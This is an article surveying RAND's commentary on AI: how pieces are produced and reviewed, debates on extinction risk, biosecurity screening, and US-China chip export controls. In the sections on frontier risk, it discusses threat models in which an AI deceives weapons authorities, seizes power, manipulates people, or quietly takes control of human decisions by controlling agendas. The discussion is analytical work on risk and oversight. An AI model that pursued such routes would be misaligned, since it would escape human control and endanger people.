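# RAND Commentary on AI Policy and Military AI

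## What RAND Commentary is and how a piece is made

RAND Commentary is the section of rand.org where RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation with long ties to the US military, publishes opinion pieces and interviews by its researchers. The pieces are as varied as RAND's research, with subjects ranging from employers' health costs to the war in Gaza. Those on artificial intelligence (AI) cover the dangers of the most capable models, the rivalry between the United States and China, and the use of AI in war. A commentary is far shorter than a RAND research report and usually urges a course of action. How much trust it deserves depends partly on how RAND handles it before publication.

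RAND began in 1946 as Project RAND, a research project backed by the US Army Air Forces, and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. The name is a contraction of "research and development". RAND has since dropped the word "Corporation" because people associate it with profit-making companies. Requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine what it studies. RAND lists American and allied governments, foundations, universities and the private sector among its sponsors. It also runs four federally funded research and development centres, which are independent bodies that do research for the US government. Most of its money comes from contracts with the US government and military, according to an undated profile by Annenberg Classroom, a civics-education site. Its president is Jason Matheny, an economist and technologist who led White House policy on technology and national security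 before RAND (2022) named him to the post.

### Authors and editors

"RAND only publishes commentary by RAND researchers," RAND tells the press, and it does not accept outside submissions or guest posts. RAND's *Media FAQs* applies the same rule to everything the organisation publishes. Outsiders can probably still co-write a commentary with RAND researchers. On 1 November 2026 the magazine Fortune ran an op-ed on employers' health costs, which Fortune's *Petra W. Rasmussen* page credits to two RAND researchers and a third author from the University of Southern California. A day later RAND had a commentary on the same subject on its homepage, under a different title. It seems likely that the two are the same piece.

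The researchers who write about AI have different backgrounds. William Marcellino, who directs the development of RAND's own AI tools, joined RAND as a linguist. Matan Chorev, who co-wrote an essay on AI for the magazine Foreign Affairs, specialises in national security and foreign policy. He joined in March 2025, and a year later RAND put him in charge of Global and Emerging Risks, the division whose remit includes the rapid advance of AI (*Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, 2026). Pokhriyal, Najera and colleagues, who wrote a longer paper on AI, worked in that division's Technology and Security Policy Center. The division does not do all of RAND's work on AI, which also covers classrooms and jobs at risk of automation. A separate division handles education and employment. Chorev is a staff member and a manager, but RAND's authorship rule does not define "researcher", so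 an adjunct may qualify too.

Some of the editors are adjuncts. One is Scott Orr, an adjunct senior commentary editor and former journalist who was once Washington correspondent for the Newark Star-Ledger. According to his RAND staff profile, *Scott Orr*, he works in the Communications and External Affairs office and guides op-eds and commentary to publication to raise public awareness of RAND's work. Research quality is handled elsewhere in RAND. When RAND (2026) made Jim Mitre its chief research officer, the job included upholding the standards for "quality and independence". RAND's public pages on standards, integrity and publishing describe no step at which the communications editors and the research managers confer about a commentary.

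### Whose view it is

In January 2013, RAND stated at the top of its list of recent pieces that they "are the analyses of the authors, and not of RAND itself," as a copy of the page kept by the University of North Texas shows. RAND's current pages on media use, publishing and research standards have no equivalent statement. The closest is a note RAND puts under some publications that they do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors. This leaves open whether RAND itself endorses what its employees write.

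The gap matters because RAND also states, as an institution, "We do not advocate for specific policies or political outcomes," while almost all of its commentary does advocate for them. One recent piece is titled "AI Can Now Design Viruses. We Need Biosecurity Guardrails Now". The statement and the commentary are easy to reconcile if the 2013 sentence still holds and the opinions belong to the authors alone.

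An ordinary op-ed is naturally read as private opinion, but pieces by RAND's leaders are harder to read that way. In RAND's *looking back on the big policy stories of 2024* (2024), the president reviews "our work" and RAND's contributions during the year, which it would be odd to call a private opinion. The same is true of RAND's *A 'Perfect Storm' of Security Risks* (2026), an interview in which Anu Narayanan, head of the National Security Research Division, explains how her division is helping the Department of War.

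### Three formats

The simplest format is a post that a researcher writes for rand.org. It carries the label "Commentary", a date and a byline. The piece on AI-designed viruses is probably an example, but RAND gives only a two-sentence summary of it on its media page and doesn't say whether it first ran elsewhere. RAND typically advertises commentary this way, so readers have to open a piece to learn where it was first published.

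A repost first appears in an outside outlet. *The Inevitable, Ongoing Failure of Israel's Gaza Strategy* (Cohen, 2023) is an example, though it is not about AI. Directly under the byline, RAND notes that the Los Angeles Times originally published the commentary and gives the date, which is the same as that of RAND's version. Cohen supports his claims with links rather than footnotes. Most lead to newspapers and aid agencies, and a couple lead to RAND studies, one of which is the source of his figure for untreated sewage flowing from Gaza into the Mediterranean. An essay on AI can also move from an outside outlet to RAND's website but carry a different label, as Chorev's did.

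The third format is an interview written up by RAND's staff. It opens without a byline, though in the Narayanan interview RAND's page data list the interviewee as the contributor. *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (February 2026) is an interview with Marcellino, who expected the year to bring "a massive cybersecurity incident". Businesses were starting to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Many of these agents relied on the model context protocol, which he described as a way for agents to communicate with each other, though it is mainly a standard for connecting a model to outside tools and data. He thought the agents were vulnerable because they trust whatever reaches them from a higher level of control, so an attacker who gets past one server can reach every level below it.

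He also expected large gains in productivity, with a major advantage for people who build AI into their work. He did not expect mass unemployment, because he thought something both brilliant and stupid would need people around it for a long time. His example was a model that can win gold in a mathematics competition and also output the claim that a person can be in two places at once by joining a video call. He compared the moment to the software revolution of the 1980s, when, he said without giving a figure, the median wages of knowledge workers "skyrocketed".

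Marcellino calls the models "brittle" because, he argues, they only find patterns. They associate "knife" with "sharp" and "cut", but have no model of why anyone would panic on seeing a three-year-old with a knife. He said they have no memory, cannot handle symbolic thought or "do" mathematics, and will always fail as complexity rises. The claim about mathematics already fit poorly with his own example of the gold medal, and it was outdated by the end of that year (2026), when AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had long left open. His argument about jobs relies on the same view of the technology, so it is weaker now than when he made it.

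The rest of the interview is mostly about RAND's own AI tools. Asked for "some really cool examples of how RAND is using AI", Marcellino describes tools that help to design wargames, search thousands of RAND reports, scan the literature, and find common patterns in one or two hundred interview transcripts. Because language models tend to return the answer that dominated their training data, he tells the model that he is a novice and asks it to set out beginning, intermediate and advanced levels of understanding, along with the usual misconceptions and the search terms an expert would use. This is useful, and experts are often franker in conversation than in print. But Marcellino gives no probabilities or method for his forecasts, and nobody could score most of them afterwards.

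### Commentary and its neighbours

RAND publishes several other kinds of text that look like commentary from a distance.

| Kind of text | How to recognise it | Review that RAND describes |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | The label "Commentary" and a date | None specific; the communications office edits it |
| Research report | A document number that begins with RR | RAND's quality-assurance process |
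| Expert Insights | A document number that begins with PE | RAND's general standards for research in its publications |
| External publication | A document number that begins with EP, and the name of an outside publisher | None specific; the outside publisher has its own |
| RAND article | The label "Article" | None specific |

Expert Insights are longer papers in which researchers give their perspective on a policy issue. External publications are journal articles, book chapters and essays that RAND researchers publish elsewhere. RAND articles are features about RAND's research and are the easiest to mistake for commentary, since many are the same length and have similar headlines. The series includes several on AI, among them a 2024 account of an experiment in which researchers role-played planning a biological attack, some with access to language models and others with only the internet.

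The labels overlap even on RAND's own site. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) is an op-ed by two RAND researchers that first ran on the Foreign Affairs website. Its page on rand.org has "Expert Insights" at the top and an external-publication number at the bottom, but does not include the word "commentary". Policy Commons, an outside library of policy documents, lists the 21-page paper by Pokhriyal and colleagues under the series "Expert Insights" and the type "commentary", but classifies a 57-page study by Garber, Smith and colleagues as a "report". A journalist could understandably make the mistake of citing any of these as "a RAND report".

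### Do the quality standards apply?

RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* date from 1997 and were last revised in 2022. Their six headings are engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. RAND uses them when a project starts, while it is under way, and when reviewers assess the finished product. Some of the requirements would be hard for any op-ed to meet. Under transparency, a research team has to document its sources of support, assumptions, data, methods and limitations. Under inclusion, it has to represent the full spectrum of perspectives and treat them fairly, whereas an op-ed usually argues for one.

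RAND's statements about what its quality standards cover are not quite consistent. *Research Integrity* promises that "research products" go through a "robust and exacting quality-assurance process", and the health division's page, *Research & Commentary*, counts commentaries in the news media as research products. Together, these statements imply that every op-ed gets the full review. But the same health page mentions quality assurance only for "RAND-produced reports and tools". RAND's description of its publishing programme applies the standards to "the research documented in our publications", and an opinion piece may not contain any research.

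No public RAND document settles whether the standards apply to commentary. A commentary probably gets an editor but no formal research review. One reason to think so is that Cohen's essay was in the newspaper and on rand.org twelve days after the Hamas attack that prompted it, which leaves little time for the process RAND describes for reports. A piece can still be reliable without that review. When an author links a claim to a RAND report, the claim has been reviewed as part of that report, and readers can check it there. Any recommendation the author then draws from the claim, such as what Washington should do, rests on the author's judgment alone.

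### From blog to commentary

On the 2013 page, RAND used "commentary" for pieces that its researchers had contributed to newspapers, magazines and websites around the world. For years afterwards, it published its own such pieces on The RAND Blog. RAND still marked these posts "Blog" in its magazine in 2020, and the rand.org menu listed "Blog Posts" in April 2024, when Silktide, a company that tests websites, recorded the site's headings. By February 2026 the Marcellino interview was labelled "Commentary", and the menu now has an entry called "Research & Commentary".

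The label therefore changed between those two dates. The most likely occasion is the redesign of the whole site on 13 November 2024, but RAND (2024) mentioned neither the blog nor a new name when it announced the redesign. The web address is harder to date. Pieces are now in a "pubs/commentary" folder, arranged by year and month. Cohen's essay from October 2023 is there too, but RAND may have put it there at the time or moved it later with the rest of the archive.

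The 2013 page lists about a hundred pieces from the preceding twelve months, many of them about Iran and Syria and none with AI in its title. In August 2026 RAND's *Artificial Intelligence* topic page held 772 items. That total includes reports, articles, commentary and other types, and RAND shows no breakdown beside it. RAND also has a *Research and Commentary* page for its work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The "Publications and Commentary" list on that page has a similar mixture of 75 items. The number of AI commentaries must be below 772, and is probably well below it.

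## Pieces on frontier AI risk and regulation

RAND's researchers contradict one another on the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They are free to do so if the opinions in a commentary belong to its authors alone.

In early 2024 RAND held a panel of five of its researchers on whether AI could threaten humanity's survival. RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) begins with the risk each of them considered biggest, and their answers differ widely. Benjamin Boudreaux expected a "slow-moving catastrophe", with harms that accumulate as they do in climate change. Jonathan Welburn feared that the owners of capital would end up holding all the wealth and making all the decisions, though he thought humanity would survive the shock. Jeff Alstott worried about the return of smallpox, because he thought a lack of knowledge has been the main barrier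 to biological weapons and AI could remove it. Nidhi Kalra worried less about AI than about climate change, nuclear war and income inequality, but did wonder what happens when people can no longer tell fact from fiction. Edward Geist saw AI as "an amplifier for human stupidity", for instance through machines that do what people ask for when they should have asked for something else.

The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reported that the experts were divided. This slightly overstates their differences, since one person could hold most of these views at once. But Kalra's ranking is a real disagreement, and so is the difference between Alstott's sudden disaster and Boudreaux's slow one, because precautions against a pandemic would do nothing to stop a gradual decline.

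### Could an AI kill everyone?

None of the five explained how AI might wipe out humanity. Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at RAND, tried to do so in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He wrote the piece for Scientific American to go with a RAND research report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

His team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They also set aside forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent, because they doubted that such numbers help policymakers.

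The hypothesis is easier to defend than it looks because of the word "conclusively". A scenario that might well kill everyone doesn't refute it unless someone can prove that everyone would die. Governments normally prepare for dangers without waiting for that kind of proof.

The team examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and judged nuclear weapons the least likely to kill everyone. Vermeer argues that even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, people are too dispersed for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout would not cover all the farmland. The result would be a cataclysm, but some people would probably survive.

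A pandemic is harder to dismiss. Vermeer calculates that a disease which killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, when a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The sum is right, since one in 10,000 of about 8.2 billion people is 820,000, even if everybody catches the disease. But the survivors would be scattered. A city of a million would have about a hundred of them and a town of 5,000 would probably have none, so the total is a poor guide to whether they could find each other, feed themselves and raise children.

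Vermeer doesn't rely on the figure. His team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would still have to find another way to destroy communities that cut themselves off.

Ordinary global warming fails the test, because people could move towards the poles. The team found that deliberately mass-producing gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide would pass, because enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. But whoever made them would have to evade international monitoring.

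An AI would need four things to carry out any of these plans: the goal of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to win people's help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. The team concluded that it would fail without all four. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone will build an AI that has them all, perhaps unintentionally. The list is probably the most useful part of the piece, since evaluators can look for each capability separately, long before any system has the full set.

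Vermeer incorrectly dates to 2024 the well-known one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* places it two months after an open letter of March 2023, so it dates from May 2023. This small error does not affect the argument.

Vermeer's case against halting AI development matters more. He argues that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI, and that they care a great deal. This is the weakest step in the piece, because someone can care a great deal about the benefits and still accept a delay if the danger is large enough. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. A halt might do more harm than that, for instance by delaying medicines for decades,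 or it might not reduce the risk at all. Vermeer doesn't estimate the benefits or the harms of a halt, so his conclusion is a personal judgment that the research doesn't support or refute.

He instead wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. These would be worth having even if AI never threatened anyone.

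### How the op-ed differs from the report

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusions at length, and they don't quite match the op-ed's.

| Threat | Vermeer's op-ed | The research report |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Would probably not kill everyone | "No plausible way" for AI to cause extinction |
| Pandemic | A plausible extinction threat | The authors could not determine how likely it is, and "cannot rule out the possibility" |
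| Extreme warming | Possible with much stronger greenhouse gases | "A true extinction threat", though AI's part in it is unclear |

The biggest difference is that the report calls the warming scenario "a potential falsification" of the hypothesis, while the op-ed introduces the hypothesis but never says whether it held up. A magazine reader could reasonably assume that it did, having just read under the headline that "a little math" shows extinction "wouldn't be that easy."

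The report also considers combined catastrophes. According to the passage quoted in The Sociable, a disease would not have to be as lethal if a second attack followed, and a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The op-ed considers its three threats separately, but its 800,000 survivors look less safe if another catastrophe follows.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

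The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, answered Vermeer in June 2025. Its main objection was that an AI could take power without killing everyone, as human conquerors usually have. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one for every 8,000 people in the country. Once in control, the Observatory argued, an AI could cause extinction by any means and at any speed it chose.

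The Dutch example is less clear-cut, because the bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion and the country surrendered to an army already inside it. An AI would need some equivalent of that army. The Observatory suggested that it might manipulate what people believe, or steal money to hire them.

One reader objected in the comments that this unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited itself to extinction and had never tried to comfort anyone about the horrors of nuclear war. That is a fair defence of the report, but it doesn't justify the op-ed's advice against a halt. Anyone deciding whether to halt has to consider everything AI might do, including seizing power and leaving most people alive.

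The Observatory replied that losing control also makes extinction easier, and this seems right. Most of the obstacles on Vermeer's list exist because the AI would have to act in secret, against people who can still resist, and then survive the collapse it had caused. An AI that already governed would have little to hide and could take as long as it needed to learn to manage without human maintainers. A year earlier, RAND had already posted a paper from the journal Science, *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), which lists "an irreversible loss of human control" among the possible dangers.

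The Observatory's second complaint was that RAND gave no reason to expect a future AI to use only these three threats. A commenter replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that a critic should start by naming one RAND had missed. Naming one would have strengthened the criticism, but Vermeer's hypothesis covers any tool an AI might have, and three examples cannot establish a claim that broad. The choice of threats did not favour his hypothesis, though, since two of the three turned out to be possible routes to extinction.

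The Observatory also found the op-ed less nuanced than the report, and it was mostly right. The report examines how an AI might cause a nuclear war and, according to the Observatory, treats two routes as serious risks: deceiving the people with authority over the weapons, and taking control of the systems without permission. The op-ed skips this and starts with an AI that has "somehow" acquired the ability to launch. On pandemics, though, the op-ed is more pessimistic than the report. The Observatory also unfairly described the authors' position as "wait and see", when Vermeer had asked for action on every threat he studied.

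### Losing control without a fight

Boudreaux, who had warned the 2024 panel about slow harms, later modeled one of them with Alvin Moon, a mathematician at RAND. In RAND's June 2026 interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, he describes how people could lose their agency, meaning the capacity to choose and pursue everything else they value. This would require very few of Vermeer's four capabilities. The AI wouldn't need a hostile goal or the ability to survive without people.

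The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. In this theory, a decisive coalition is a set of members who can settle the matter if they agree, whatever the others want. Boudreaux and Moon add AIs to the groups and track how many humans and how many AIs the decisive coalitions contain.

For example, in a hypothetical committee of five people that votes by majority, any three members can decide, so there are ten possible coalitions of three. If an AI replaces one of the people, only four of those coalitions are still all human. If AIs hold two seats, only one is. If they hold three, the humans can no longer decide anything by themselves, and the AIs can. Boudreaux calls this route "AI enfranchisement", because the AIs in effect become members of the group. In "disenfranchisement", the organisation automates the decision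 and leaves people out of it.

He considers a third route, agenda control, the most subtle. Here the AI has no vote, but it determines which options the voters see. Suppose that three councillors have money for one project, and that an AI sifts the proposals and puts two of them on a shortlist. The councillors would rank the four proposals like this:

| Councillor | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
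|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Clinic | Library | Park | Road |
| Ben | Clinic | Park | Road | Library |
| Cleo | Road | Library | Park | Clinic |

If the councillors saw all the projects, the clinic would win with two votes out of three. But the AI leaves it out. Of the remaining projects, the library beats the park by two votes to one, the park beats the road, and the road beats the library, so any of the three can win depending on which are shortlisted. Each councillor has still voted freely, and the minutes record a human decision. The AI doesn't need to prefer any project, since a sorting method that happens to undervalue clinics would have the same effect.

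Committee chairs and civil servants have always had this power, but Boudreaux worries about how decisions to delegate to AI could accumulate. Each may be sensible, but after thousands or millions of them, no human might really be deciding anything. He says people might not be able to reverse this because the AIs would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

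Boudreaux proposes an "agency audit" as a remedy. When a new model comes out, evaluators already check whether it could help with a cyberattack or increase biological risks, and he wants a similar check of its effect on human decision-making. He would measure how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles.

The override rate is the least convincing of these. A low rate could mean that people have stopped thinking, or that the AI is usually right. It also would not reflect what happened to the councillors, since the AI never gave them a recommendation to reject. An auditor would have to compare the shortlist with the full set of proposals.

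The audits are still in development, and the interview includes no data on whether human agency is declining. Boudreaux feels that his own agency has grown, since he can now build apps and simulations that he never expected to be able to make. But he writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he suspects he would otherwise accept whatever it gave him.

### Engineered viruses

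RAND's researchers have also disagreed about biological weapons, the risk Alstott fears. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) listed RAND experts among those who thought that the language models of the time did not increase the risk, partly because there was too little data to train them on. A few months later, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) were more worried in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*. One of the co-authors, Greg McKelvey, went further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argued that existing models could already guide a motivated user towards a weapon. Better models probably explain only part of this shift, since the first two publications are just months apart.

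Guerra (2026) put the danger slightly further in the future in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, an op-ed published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 4 September. It is probably the same piece as "AI Can Now Design Viruses. We Need Biosecurity Guardrails Now", since RAND's summary of that piece is very similar, describing it as a call to build a layered defence while there is time.

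A study in the journal Science prompted the piece. The researchers used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria, not people. RAND's title is more alarming than the text, in which Guerra states that AI cannot yet design viruses that infect humans. The experiment took elite scientists, excellent laboratories and hundreds of designs. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) likewise describes the amount of manual laboratory work needed as a barrier to making weapons. Alstott's 2024 claim that attackers mainly lack knowledge therefore looks too simple.

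Guerra proposes several layers of defence because each has gaps. The first is mandatory screening by the companies that make DNA and RNA to order. They would have to verify that customers are legitimate researchers, keep records, and check orders against a list of dangerous sequences. The second is restricting access to the most sensitive data on viruses, which developers could use to train biological AI models. Some attackers would get past both, so Guerra adds early detection of outbreaks and better methods for tracing an engineered virus to its source, hoping that the certainty of being caught will deter attackers. The last layer is a response fast enough to make an attack pointless, which strategists call deterrence by denial.

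Deterrence should work best on governments and organised groups. It would do less to stop someone who doesn't mind being caught. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes possible attackers ranging from "lone wolves" to state-backed groups. The article covers the RAND report that Guerra led, which sets out nine measures and appeared a few weeks before the op-ed.

Restricting data is the most contentious of the proposals, because biologists rely on open data to find cures. Guerra admits this in both places, and told Owens that the answer was tiered access, with the riskiest datasets open only to legitimate scientists. Whether this would work depends on how training data translate into what a model can do, and Allison Berke, an engineer at RAND, told Scientific American that this is unclear. Restricting data on a particular kind of virus would help a lot if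 a model needs that data to design one. If the model can extrapolate from general data on viruses, the restrictions would slow science and protect much less.

### Regulation

Screening is the proposal closest to becoming law. Guerra reports that the heads of all the leading AI companies endorsed an approach to screening in June 2026 and that federal legislation has been proposed. The existing American rules come from a 2024 framework that covers only federally funded research. An executive order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) could not establish whether the office had done so. Guerra's demand for a mandatory scheme therefore addresses a real gap, although the scheme would not reach suppliers abroad. Guerra acknowledges this limit and asks for international coordination, particularly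 with China.

RAND's research on regulation is more tentative than its commentary. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked which laws and policies would do most to prevent cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control, and acknowledged at the start that the effectiveness of the various measures is uncertain. They surveyed 24 experts in the United States using the Delphi method, in which people answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing what the others think. The results are still opinions, but they were collected systematically from two dozen people, whereas Vermeer, Boudreaux and Guerra each recommend a course of action on their own authority. None of those three estimates how much risk the recommendation would remove.

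## Pieces on US-China competition and military AI

In early 2025, Lennart Heim, who led RAND's research on compute, wrote three commentaries about the role of AI chips in the rivalry between the United States and China. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run AI models. Heim was responding to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had reported training a model about as good as GPT-4 for only $5.6 million. American technology shares plunged, and some people concluded that US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, had failed or even backfired.

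In *The Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), Heim writes that it was too early to judge US chip export controls because the first real restrictions dated only from October 2023. Washington had announced controls a year earlier, but Nvidia then made the H800, a chip that complied with the rules and did DeepSeek's work about as well as the H100 that Nvidia sold to Americans. Heim and Ashley Lin report in *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which RAND reposted from The Wire China, that the Commerce Department noticed its mistake after a month and took until October 2023 to correct it.

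The chips DeepSeek already owned kept working. Heim and Huang, who wrote a version of the January piece for the newsletter ChinaTalk, add that the company ran Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. They also note that its reported costs covered only the final training run, not staff, data or earlier experiments.

The argument about delay is reasonable, but it can be used to explain away almost any Chinese success. Heim made it partly testable by predicting that the controls would hurt Chinese companies when they had to replace or expand their data centres, especially if the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips each.

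### How equal models can come from unequal compute

Heim's third piece made the bolder prediction that China would "likely match U.S. AI model capabilities" in 2025. ChinaTalk published it on 29 April as *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. Three days later, RAND reposted the text under a more cautious title, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Heim argued that parity wouldn't matter much because America's lasting advantage is its total amount of compute.

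He compares compute to factory equipment. A company with one factory can make as good a product as a competitor with ten, but it can't make as many units or try out as many new designs. Similarly, training a leading model takes only a fraction of a country's chips, so both countries have enough to do it.

His chart gives the United States 77 per cent of compute and China 12 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that training one flagship model takes 2 of those percentage points:

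| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 77 | 12 | 6.4 to 1 |
| Left after training one flagship model | 75 | 10 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Left after training five | 67 | 2 | 33.5 to 1 |

The two countries' flagship models could get identical scores on every benchmark, but the country with more chips would have more compute left for experiments and customers. Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their compute to run models for users, and some of that work produces training data for the next model. Heim describes the models as "virtual employees" and expects the country with more chips to run more of them.

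He puts the American advantage at "roughly 10 times", but his chart implies about six. His argument works with either number.

Time also helps the country with less compute. Lin and Heim say that better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months for 12 years. Their "staggering 262,000-fold reduction" is 18 halvings compounded, so it is only as reliable as the eight-month estimate. At that rate, a lab with half its rival's compute could reproduce the rival's model eight months later. Heim and Huang call this the "access effect". The same discoveries also let the lab with more compute build a better model, which they call the "performance effect", so the follower may never catch up.

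### Did China catch up?

Chinese AI models trailed American ones in 2025, at least on the broadest measure, an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, and always at least four.

At the end of 2025 the best Chinese models, from Alibaba and Moonshot, scored about 145. OpenAI's o3, released 13 days before Heim's piece appeared in ChinaTalk, scored 147, and the margins of error overlap. So China had more or less caught up with the American models available when Heim made his forecast, but by the end of the year Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.

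Many of the measurements from 2026 suggest a much smaller gap. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top models at 2.7 per cent, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. A model from the Chinese company Zhipu also topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which AI agents write software. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure is close to Stanford's.

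The gap looks larger when measured in time. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

The gap between China and the United States is probably better measured in months than in percentages, because a percentage depends heavily on how hard the test is and where its scale begins. On Epoch AI's index, 145 is only about 6 per cent below 154, but American companies took seven months to get from 147 to 154. Measured in time, China has stayed roughly the same distance behind as American companies have advanced, and Heim's forecast was wrong.

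His claim about compute has held up better. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion across three years. This compares four companies with one, so it exaggerates the national difference. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the American advantage at about five times. It cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and tentatively estimates that sanctions make their compute 60 per cent more expensive. Together, these figures imply that American companies were adding about 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese ones, the same ratio as in Heim's chart.

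The eight-month rule implies that a lab with a sixth of its rival's compute should be about 21 months behind, but the Chinese lag is much shorter. This may be partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses, so the difference in compute between two flagship models can be far smaller than the difference between the two countries. Chinese labs may also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

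Heim's prediction that limited compute would restrict how many Chinese companies could work at the frontier looks doubtful. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier champions and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese labs. Most of those dozens are presumably some way behind the leaders, so this doesn't refute Heim, but it is the opposite of what the factory analogy suggests.

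Heim's policy advice would have been the same whether or not China caught up. If China fell behind, the controls were working, and if it drew level, they would still limit how widely it could use its models. The forecast therefore matters less to his case than the headline suggests. His case is also hard to test, since he doesn't say what result would persuade him to drop the controls.

### Do the controls backfire?

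Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues the opposite, that the controls may be speeding up China's progress. In its account, Chinese engineers who can't buy more chips learn to do more with the ones they have, while American companies lose sales. Two other RAND researchers, Carter Price and Brien Alkire, accept at least part of this. In a summary from RAND's newsletter, they say limits on chips pushed companies like DeepSeek to optimise, which lowered the cost of training and running their models.

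Lin and Heim point out in reply that efficiency improves everywhere, including at American companies that have plenty of chips. They concede that scarcity may make it improve faster, but argue that scarcity also prevents experiments, so the overall effect is harmful. They add that if having less compute led to better ideas, small startups would lead the field.

The comparison with startups is weak because a typical startup is short of money, staff and data as well as chips, whereas DeepSeek had a large cluster and plenty of money. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that "the embargo on high-end chips" was the problem and that funding never had been. His remark supports Lin and Heim's argument better than the startup comparison does, since he had worked under the restrictions and still wanted more chips.

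Their reply on self-reliance is also weak. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers now have an incentive to build an entirely domestic chip supply chain. Lin and Heim say that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, was falling further behind. Its 910B was only 1.2 times as good as its first-generation chip, while the industry's leaders were tripling performance between generations. But this describes Huawei in early 2025. The worry is that a protected domestic market might eventually produce a serious competitor, and a comparison over one generation of chips can't rule that out.

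How well the controls work also depends on enforcement, which Heim describes as a series of failures. In the worst one, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary, enough to match about a million H100s. By comparison, even high estimates put smuggling at tens of thousands of chips. Chinese companies also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, because the new restrictions leaked in July 2024 and the government didn't impose them until December.

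Lin and Heim wanted Washington to ban the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that was still good at running models, and to give the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, more money and technical staff. These are sensible ways to make the controls work as intended. Heim credits the controls with having "substantially slowed" China, but he doesn't show by how much, because he doesn't estimate where China would have been without them.

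### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a more drastic way to manage competition over AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A country that built such a system would endanger every other country if it lost control of it, and could dominate them if it kept control. Its rivals would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, by means ranging from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage alone would deter countries from trying to build such a system. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

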